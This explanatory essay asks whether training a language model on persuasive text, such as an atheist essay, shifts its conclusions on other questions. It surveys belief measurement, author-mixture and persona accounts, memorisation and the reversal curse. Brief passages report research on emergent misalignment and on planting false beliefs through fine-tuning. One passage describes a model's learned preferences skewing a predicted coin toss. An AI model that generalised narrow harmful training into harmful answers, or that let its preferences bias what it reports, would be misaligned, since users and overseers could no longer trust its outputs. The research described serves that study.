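# Does training on persuasive text change what a language model concludes elsewhere?

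## The question and the training it concerns

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and much of that text was written to persuade, including sermons, newspaper columns, party manifestos and product reviews. How this affects a model is an open research question. Training on a compelling argument might make the model favour the argument's conclusion on questions the argument didn't address, or the model might only learn to reproduce the argument when a prompt calls for it.

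In the Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether writing a good essay arguing for atheism would make future AIs trained on it more likely to be atheists. Alexander doubts that one essay would have much effect. Suppose the essay argues that a good and all-powerful God would not permit the suffering there is, so no such God exists. Several things could happen to a model trained on it.

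- The model can quote the essay and does little else with it.
- When a user asks about God, the model argues the essay's case.
- The model draws consequences that the essay left unstated, for instance that prayer does not heal the sick.
- Its answers change on moral or political questions that have nothing to do with God.
- Nothing changes that anyone can measure.

### Tokens and the training loss

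A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again.

Training uses existing text, so the program can check each prediction against the real next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define the penalty, or loss, as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the essay contains "a good God would not permit such suffering" and the model gave "suffering" a probability of 0.10, the loss for that token is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. If the model gives it 0.40 after more training, the loss falls to about 0.92, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The training program averages these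 losses over many tokens, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average. The calculation does not measure whether the sentence is true or the argument is good.

### From raw text to an assistant

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage in the making of one family of models.

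The first and largest stage is **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources. A 1,500-token essay would be about one four-billionth of that total.

**Midtraining** has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the term usually means further next-token training on selected documents, after pretraining and before developers train the model to be an assistant. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on code, mathematics and question answering, and its developers then added another 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. These stages produce a **base model**, which continues text and has no fixed character. Given the line "Does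 God exist?", a base model might produce a sermon, a forum argument or the next question on a philosophy exam.

**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports a total of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, less than one percent of the pretraining total. The effect is larger than that share suggests, because this stage teaches the model how to answer users, including users who ask about God.

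The cleanest test of the atheism essay would be to train two models from scratch, identical except that only one trained on the essay. Hardly anyone can afford that. Training the large Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Researchers therefore tend to use **fine-tuning**, additional training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. One version, **synthetic document fine-tuning**, uses large numbers of machine-written documents that all presuppose or support a chosen claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which is far more concentrated than one part in four billion. Such experiments show what concentrated exposure can do to a model, but they probably overstate the effect of a single essay.

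### An argument in the prompt and an argument in the weights

A user can also paste the essay into the prompt and ask the model to assess it. Researchers call material supplied this way in-context. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values inside the network, and leaves the weights unchanged. The next conversation starts from the same state as before if the essay isn't in its prompt.

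Arguments can substantially change a model's stated beliefs while they remain in its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after having them debate or read. GPT-5's stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety questions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4's stated beliefs on political questions shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts by political writers.

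Such numbers don't necessarily carry over to training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, descriptions of fictional celebrities put the name first ("Daphne Barrington" is the director of a certain film), and the test supplied the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on it. Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for drawing a conclusion from facts the model saw only in training, and Lampinen and colleagues found it less reliable than reasoning over a prompt.

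Fine-tuning, however, holds up better than prompting when a claim is challenged. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, either with a highly convincing prompt or by synthetic document fine-tuning. Both versions of the model used the claims in related tasks. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the fine-tuned model mostly did not. A difference in the data helps reconcile this result with that of Lampinen and colleagues. Their celebrity data stated bare facts in one direction, while Slocum and colleagues' documents described from many angles a world in which the claim was true, and often spelled out its implications.

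### Five steps of generalisation distance

How far a test question lies from the training text is its **generalisation distance**. For the essay on suffering, the scale runs as follows.

| Step | Sample question | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | Complete the sentence: "A good and all-powerful God would not permit…" | The model has stored the sentence. |
| Paraphrase | Does the pain in the world count against a kind and almighty creator? | The model has stored the claim in a form that survives new words. |
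| Same topic | Does the order in nature show that somebody designed it? | The essay never discusses design, but the model now leans towards atheism whenever God comes up. |
| Consequence | Strangers pray for a patient who does not know about it. Do the patient's chances improve? | If there is no God, nobody answers the prayer, and the model has to work that out. |
| Unrelated domain | Should a city cap rents? | Logic gives no route from the essay to rents. The link would have to be an association, such as a guess about what else the authors of atheist essays tend to think. |

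The steps are roughly ordered and not evenly spaced, and a question's place among them depends on the text. If the essay had included a paragraph on prayer, the question about the patient would be only a paraphrase. Every step also requires comparing the model trained on the essay with the same model without that training. Many models would say that secret prayer does nothing for a patient even if they had never trained on this essay, so only the difference between the two models counts as an effect.

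Researchers have ordered their tests in similar ways. Lampinen and colleagues used what they describe as a rough order of difficulty: rephrased facts, reversed facts, two-step deductions, and inferences about a category for which the training text gave a single fact. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study of models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations, found that political shifts shrank as questions moved away from the training material, but that the training still had an effect even on a distant task, which measured gender bias.

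### What counts as a belief

Suppose the model trains on the essay and then answers "no" when asked "Does God exist?" The question is close to the essay's wording, so a model that had only memorized a few sentences could give the same answer. The answer alone therefore doesn't show that the model now believes there is no God.

In these experiments, a belief is a pattern of behaviour that stays consistent across contexts, possibly with matching representations inside the network. This definition does not imply consciousness. A model has **internalised** a conclusion if the conclusion affects its answers to paraphrased questions, questions about the conclusion's consequences and unrelated questions, and if the effect persists when the model is challenged. **Context-bound reproduction** means repeating the training text's wording or stance only when a prompt resembles that text. Many cases fall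 between the two, so Slocum and colleagues treat belief depth as a matter of degree.

In one case, they trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when it was asked to find the error in a passage that asserted the false law, it correctly identified the law as the error. The two tests support opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the false law, so running only one of them could have misled an experimenter.

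A model's stated beliefs and its actions can also shift by different amounts. Geng and colleagues measured both, using a task in which each available action implied a stance to measure the actions. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% and its actions by 40.0%. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% and its actions by 40.6%.

The notion of belief can still be useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects only noisily. They used 16 prompts to question a range of models about each of 500 cases, for example whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. Some prompts called for a probability, some called for a decision, and some offered a bet. From a model's answers to one group of prompts, they inferred a single number per case, which they used to predict its answers to the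 rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80 and 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. So it helps to think of a strong model as having one underlying belief about each case, but you have to ask in many forms to find it. The three domains they chose (kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments) all have answers that people can check. They did not test whether a model's views on God or rent control are equally consistent.

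Other researchers look inside the network, often with a probe, a small separate program that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that an internal pattern counts as a belief only to the extent that it meets four criteria. It should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that the model's output depends on it. The criterion of use matters most for the atheism essay, because a probe might detect that the network has registered the essay's conclusion even if that conclusion plays no part in any of the model's answers.

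### Who has a stake in the answer

Some authors already write with AI training in mind. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Cowen (2025) advises everyone who publishes online to do so, partly to teach the models facts and partly to persuade them. Cowen argues that "persuading the LLMs, even a smidgen, boosts your influence", because more and more people will put their questions to chatbots. Teaching a fact succeeds once the model can repeat it to a user who asks, but to have much effect, persuasion has to carry over to questions the writer did not foresee.

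In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives advice that he labels as speculation. He recommends that writers make their pages easy for web crawlers to collect, state their values and preferences, and favour nonfiction. The last recommendation rests on what is in effect a hypothesis about generalisation distance, that nonfiction helps a model predict many unrelated texts while a novel helps it predict only similar ones. For example, models know a lot about Harry Potter but never suggest travelling by magic fireplace to a user who is late for work. Gwern also warns against outright attempts to manipulate models, because models detect them. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay on Cowen, Gwern and the practice they recommend, leaves open whether a writer's influence would compound over generations of models or weaken as models reason more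 for themselves.

Developers also face this question, because they decide which texts a model trains on and how often. Ettinger and colleagues selected a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, and deliberately repeated documents that scored well on quality. A polished essay might therefore appear several times, while a clumsy one might be left out. If training on an argument changes only the model's answers to similar questions, a developer who worries about slant can check those topics directly. If it also changes answers elsewhere, the developer has to check subjects that nobody would think to connect with the text.

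Governments, campaigns and public relations firms can publish far more than any essayist, and state media already do. They may also need a smaller effect on the model. An essayist who hopes to make future AIs wiser needs the training to change their conclusions on other subjects, but a ministry that wants a favourable answer about its own policy only needs the model to repeat the official line when users ask about it.

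## Why predicting an argument's words need not mean accepting it

A collection of web pages that includes an essay arguing for atheism also includes sermons, catechisms and replies to essays like it. A model that gave atheist sentences a high probability everywhere would predict the sermons badly. To predict both kinds of page well, it has to infer from the surrounding text what kind of writer produced each page. So a model could become very good at continuing the essay without becoming more likely to tell a user that God does not exist.

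### A mixture of possible authors

One way to make this precise is to treat the model as a mixture of possible authors. If *a* stands for a type of author, then

p(next token | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(next token | a, context)

The model estimates how likely each type of author is, given the text so far, and what each type would write next. Its prediction is the average of these continuations, weighted by how likely each type is. Training on an atheist's essay might improve the model's estimate of what an atheist would write, or it might raise the estimated probability that the author is an atheist. Only the second change makes the model more likely to favour atheism when the prompt gives no hint of who is writing.

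The idea goes back at least to Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, who tested it on an invented encyclopedia. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of propositions, a third from authors who believed a different set, and a third from authors who believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote each one. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that type's beliefs.

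The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and so does a set of articles sampled from the network, but each article is mostly consistent. Andreas concludes that a model trained on text by people who disagree should not be expected to hold any belief as a whole, since the beliefs belong to the authors it models. The model can still follow an argument for a claim that hardly anyone accepts. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to predict what else someone who believed this would think.

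### From authors to characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They build on the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described a language model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. On this view a chatbot plays a part, but unlike an actor, it has not chosen the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chose an object. If you ask the chatbot to reveal its object, it names one that fits all its previous answers. If you regenerate the reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A conversation likewise narrows down the characters the model might be playing, but the model never commits to one. They conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

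Even then, it can still make sense to ask whether an essay changes what a model believes. Shanahan's follow-up, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), concedes that when a chatbot answers factual questions as a helpful assistant, there is little difference between role play and the real thing. That fits the behavioural definition of belief used so far. If the model plays one character in nearly every conversation, and that character gives consistent answers about God, users will get those answers whatever else the model could have written.

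Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, extend the account to post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training should make the Assistant more like that character. A stricter version of the theory treats fine-tuning as ordinary conditioning, in which each example is evidence about who is speaking. They think this version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

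A network can do all this without containing a separate component for each character. *R²A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, but presents the split as a description of what the model does, not of how it is built.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let X be the claim that there is no God. On a neutral prompt such as "Does God exist?", suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to an author who favours X. Authors who favour X endorse it 90% of the time, and all others endorse it 10% of the time. The chance that the model endorses X is then

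0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34.

Training the model on essays that argue for X might only make it better at recognising them. After a typical opening line, it might give a probability of 0.99 that the author favours X, up from 0.80 before training. It would then predict the rest of the essay better, but the neutral prompt contains no such line, so its answer there would stay at 0.34.

Training might instead raise the probability the model gives such an author on the neutral prompt (the prior) from 0.30 to 0.50. The probability of endorsement then rises to 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50.

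The prior could also stay at 0.30 while the *other* authors become more likely to endorse X, say 30% of the time, a possibility the author-mixture account tends to leave in the background. That gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.48, almost the same answer as before. This is how a model handles facts that everyone accepts. Almost any author it simulates, religious or not, will say that Paris is the capital of France. If an essay really persuaded a model in this sense, characters with no prior sympathy for its conclusion would start to endorse it.

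All these models might complete the essay's sentences equally well. An experimenter has to ask neutral questions to find out whether a model's answer has changed, and then specify different authors in the prompt to find out why.

### Why the loss depends so little on the prior

Training favors changes that lower the loss, so it matters how much a model can lower its loss by raising its prior. The reduction is large only when the model has to predict an endorsement of X with no clue about the author. Essays seldom begin that way, because a title, a tone or a first sentence usually reveals the author's stance. The table extends the invented example to show how much a higher prior reduces the loss on a statement that endorses X.

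| What the model has seen so far | Probability of endorsement, prior 0.30 | Probability of endorsement, prior 0.50 | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue about the author | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| An opening 20 times likelier from an author who favours X | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Several paragraphs, together 1,000 times likelier from such an author | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.001 |

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the same process in a model trained only on artificial languages, with a new language for every sequence. As the text gets longer, probability concentrates on the language that produced it, and the model's predictions become more precise.

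Under the mixture equation, raising the prior from 0.30 to 0.50 can multiply the probability of a text by at most 0.50/0.30, so it lowers the total loss on an essay of any length by at most ln(0.50/0.30), or about 0.51. Raising the probability of the single word "suffering" from 0.10 to 0.40 lowers the loss by 1.39. Learning the essay's phrasing can therefore reduce the loss far more than changing the prior over who is writing.

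A small gain can still add up over many documents. In pretraining, sermons push the model's prior for atheism down and atheist essays push it up, and the two roughly balance when the prior matches the mix of authors in the corpus. Fine-tuning on thousands of essays for X, and none against it, removes that balance. Even then, the model could learn that documents *in this format* favour X without changing its answers to users.

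An experiment with a different aim supports the idea that context in the training data can limit how far a learned behaviour spreads. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and also showed them on unrelated prompts. They then trained again with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. This second model answered in English when tested without the instruction, though it still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

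By the same reasoning, an essay headed "The case against God" might change a model's own answers less than the same claims placed without warning in a gardening column. This is an extrapolation, since an explicit instruction is a much stronger cue than a title. The model also has to understand the cue. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction based on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Even models that they had fine-tuned on insecure code with a protective instruction could still give harmful answers on other subjects when a test prompt said "You write insecure code".

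### Why the effect may spread anyway

According to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the mixture equation holds exactly only if a hidden source, drawn at random, generates each training sequence and the model has unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation. Otherwise, the trained model only approximates the mixture. Real models meet none of these conditions, so there are several ways an essay's conclusion could affect what they conclude in other contexts.

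All the authors a model simulates share one set of weights, so an adjustment that improves the prediction of atheist essays also alters, at least slightly, the calculation for every other text. Marks and colleagues report a case where the Assistant's preferences affected the prediction of a user's words. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's task, with heads meaning a probability puzzle and tails meaning helping to poison a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the task the Assistant prefers, while the base model typically stayed near 50%. A model that kept its simulated authors separate would not have shifted, because the user was writing the message and the Assistant's preferences can't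 affect a coin toss. However, the shift came from extensive post-training, and a handful of essays would presumably have much less effect.

Limited capacity has the same effect. A model can't store a full set of opinions for every writer on the web, so it has to reuse material across similar writers. Andreas points out that real models infer their authors much less reliably than the toy network does. In one example, a model wrote in a single passage that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother always made it for them.

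Training may also favour simple solutions, and "X is true" is a shorter rule than "X is true in essays that open like this one, and otherwise carry on as before". Marks and colleagues make a related argument about post-training, that a network will tend to reuse the personas it already has because building new mechanisms is harder. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't settle which rule is simpler for a given essay. A model that already distinguishes believers from atheists can treat another atheist essay as the work of an atheist without learning a new rule.

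Last, persuasive text could affect a model's conclusions through the Assistant character. If post-training builds the Assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining, the Assistant may adopt those characters' opinions. An essay could then matter by changing what the model predicts a helpful, well-read, polite person would think about God, even if it didn't change the model's predictions about the average author.

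### Alexander's dilemma

In the November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post that introduced the atheism essay, Alexander gave roughly the following argument for doubting that such writing could matter.

1. Companies will not leave a subject as sensitive as religion to the training corpus. They will train in neutrality, and whatever else they train in will pull the model's religious opinions along with it.
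2. Suppose that fails, and the model takes a weighted average of everything written about religion. Then one essay is a drop in the ocean.
3. Suppose instead that the model thinks the question through for itself. Then a superintelligence will go far beyond anything the essay could add.
4. So a writer has influence only if there is some middle ground between averaging and independent thought, and it is unclear what theory of AI motivation would supply one.

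Premise 1 is probably right about "Does God exist?", because developers can foresee that question and train on it directly. It is weaker for less closely related questions. A company may train an assistant to be neutral about God without considering whether it should expect prayer to heal a stranger. Alexander's aside that training for helpfulness seems to draw models towards Buddhism also counts against the idea that post-training cleanly overrides pretraining. Nobody set out to train Buddhism, so if training for helpfulness produces it, presumably the two are associated somewhere in the pretraining text, and that text still influences the model. A later section covers the empirical question of how much of this influence survives post-training.

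Premise 2 is true of atheism, on which people have been writing for millennia, but far less has been written about most subjects. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, gives the example of "glue work", a term for under-recognised coordination work. Tanya Reilly popularised the term in a talk, and GPT-5 uses it immediately when someone asks about such work. Goedecke argues that models train on far more discussion of a popular piece than on the piece itself, so readers who argue about it multiply its weight. But "glue work" is a useful label that met little opposition, and its spread doesn't show that training changed a model's conclusions about anything. Goedecke agrees with Alexander that writing to shape an AI's personality is pointless.

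The larger problem with premise 2 is that a language model answers with what a likely author would say *in this context*, not with the average of its corpus. For a chatbot, the context is a conversation with an assistant. Forum arguments about God could outnumber careful essays a thousand to one and still have little effect on the answer, if the model has learned that assistants don't write like people in forum arguments.

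Premise 3 holds for arguments that a capable reasoner could reconstruct alone, such as the argument from suffering, but not for testimony. A model can't work out by thinking what happened in a village that only one person wrote about. Reflection alone may not settle questions of value either, because a reasoner has to start from some view of what matters. If the persona account is right, the character that writes a model's reasoning may also influence its conclusions, since that reasoning is text too. A sceptic and a theologian can both think hard about suffering and reach different conclusions. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat their written reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour, so this influence is only a possibility.

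The argument leaves out the case in which text changes which character the assistant is, a candidate for the middle ground in step 4. The essay would only have to affect what the model takes an assistant-like character to believe. It would compete with the much smaller body of writing that resembles an assistant's, and would not have to outweigh the whole corpus or teach a superintelligence anything new. Text that describes an assistant outright can shape the character in this way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. An essay about God describes no assistant, so its influence would be less direct and may be much weaker.

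### What each account predicts

Averaging, the author mixture and independent reflection lead to different expectations as questions move away from the essay.

| Step | Averaging | Author mixture | Reflective reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | A tiny rise, in proportion to the essay's share of the corpus | A clear rise, because the wording identifies the author | The model can complete the sentence whether or not it agrees |
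| Paraphrase | A tiny rise | A rise if the question still sounds like the essay, and otherwise only if the prior has moved | A rise if the argument is good and new to the model |
| Same topic (design in nature) | No change | A move towards what atheist authors say about design, if the prior has moved | A change only as far as the conclusion bears on design |
| Consequence (secret prayer) | No change, since the essay never mentions prayer | A move towards what atheist authors say about prayer, if the prior has moved | A change as far as the logic goes |
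| Unrelated domain (rent caps) | No change | A move if atheist authors tend to share a view on rents | No change |

The question about rents best distinguishes the accounts, because only the author mixture allows the answer to change at all. Another test is to vary the quality of the argument. A reflective reasoner should respond to a sound essay and ignore a bad one, whereas a model that infers authors should learn much the same thing from both if the same sort of person would write them. A third test is to name an author in the prompt. If the essay has only made the model expect such authors more often, the effect should disappear when the prompt asks for a bishop's answer. If the bishop's answer is less confident that God exists than it was before training, the essay has changed something shared by the authors the model represents.

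Research on emergent misalignment bears on how fast such changes should fade with distance from the training data. In this related effect, fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and training data on 822 real chatbot prompts. They used the base model's internal representations to measure how far each prompt lay from the training data. The further away the prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before this training. Distance made no such difference when they instead prompted a model to act evil, which counts against the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

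This counts against a wholesale switch of character, which should show up everywhere. It is less of a problem for the author mixture, where every prompt carries some evidence about who is speaking. The newly favoured author would appear when a question resembles the training data, but not when it strongly suggests somebody else. Open-endedness may also explain part of the trend, because for three of the four datasets the closer prompts tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly.

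Format also mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues kept the training data's content but recast advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similar fragility. A few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length. So if a model's views on rent control change after it trains on atheist essays, the experimenter has to check whether essays of the same length and format that argue for something else change them just as much.

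## When a model stores wording and little else

The easiest question on the scale of generalisation distance asks a model to finish a sentence from the essay. A model can pass by storing the sentence word for word, which researchers call **verbatim memorisation**, but the stored wording may not affect any other answer. So it matters how often models store text this way and what else they need before they can use what they stored.

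### The extraction test

Researchers test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the start and checking whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token passage followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs exactly *s* when it is given that passage and always picks the most likely next token. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens for the prompt and 50 for the continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

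Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, using passages from the models' 825 gigabytes of training text. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in that text, but the success rate rose steadily for passages with tens or hundreds of copies. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the success rate. Longer prompts also raised it, and the largest model could complete 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

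Those percentages come from a sample chosen to favour repeated text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models can reproduce between 0.1% and 10% of all their training sequences, depending on the model and the extraction procedure. A model trained on the atheism essay only once probably can't reproduce it word for word.

Language models can store long passages of famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly exact passages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models. The longest unbroken run was 821 words for GPT-4.1 and 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 produced much less of *A Game of Thrones*, about 3,700 words in total, or 1.3% of the book. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, a newsletter report on work by Xinyue Liu and colleagues,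 explains that book text can stay in the weights even if the model normally doesn't output it.

A correct completion also doesn't prove that a model trained on the text, because models sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes. Carlini and colleagues allowed for this by giving the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that every extraction test needs to compare training text with similar text from outside the training data. This comparison would be especially important for the atheism essay, because so many people have written about God and suffering that a model could finish some of its sentences without having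 seen them.

The extraction test is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which the model reproduces a text's content in different words. It observes that models very often learn facts and styles without memorising any document that contains them. A model can also recite a text perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple question about it.

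### Recited but not usable

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography that gave a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked at Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small networks from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions and answers about half the people ("Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?") and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who appeared in none of the fine-tuning questions.

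The results depended on how many ways the training data told each person's story.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about people in the second half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, all in the standard order | 41% |
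| Five differently worded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |

In the first condition, the network could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered few questions about them correctly. Most of its correct answers concerned birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Extra repetition and a bigger network both make recitation more likely, but a network more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes over the same biographies.

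To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the network's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time at earlier points and 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name. The network had tied the employer to all the preceding text (this birth date, this town, this university) rather than to the person. A question that mentions only the person's name contains none of that text. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

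If arguments work the same way, a model might link the essay's conclusion to the sentences that lead up to it rather than to God or suffering. Identical copies on five hundred websites would then help the model recite the essay, while explanations from five hundred people, in their own words and in different orders, would help the model use it. This gives some support to Goedecke's view that a piece gains its influence through the people who discuss it. But many of those people will disagree with the essay. A rebuttal restates the argument in new words, so it can teach a model the argument while giving it reasons to reject the conclusion.

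The problem may be milder in commercial models. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on people with a single biography reached 86.6%, and ordinary training data contain plenty of questions and answers. Varied biographies for some people also raised accuracy for others who had only one, so other writing on a familiar subject may help a model use what it learns from a single essay. The steps of an argument are also connected, whereas the facts in a biography are arbitrary (nothing about Anya's name suggests Meta), and a large model will already have learned a great deal about God and suffering before it is trained on the essay.

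Large models still rely on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's internal representation of a prompt with its representations of a paraphrase and of a text that shares the prompt's words but not its meaning. The text with the same words can be closer to the prompt than the paraphrase is. The results suggest that this tendency arises largely in pretraining and that post-training may not remove it.

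### The reversal curse

Training on paraphrases doesn't help a model answer every question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn to produce A when given B. They invented 30 facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and 30 that put the name first. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, keeping the name and description in the same order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

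When a prompt gave the description, the largest version of GPT-3 supplied the right name, such as the composer's, 96.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. For the facts that put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. In reverse, the fine-tuned model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better. Adding other facts to the training set in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible, didn't help either. Yet a model that has "A is B" in its prompt reverses it easily.

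Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

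One possible explanation is the training loss. When a sentence runs from A to B, the loss rewards the model for predicting B after A but not A after B, so training does little to store the link from B to A.

Later research supports this explanation and shows how to avoid the failure. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and got far better results on reversals. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models can handle inverse relations, such as parent and child, and that word order causes the failure. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

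These remedies may teach the model two separate facts rather than one it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. The model could reverse a fact only if training had made it predict the first item as well as the second. Even then, the internal evidence suggested that the model stored each direction as a separate entry.

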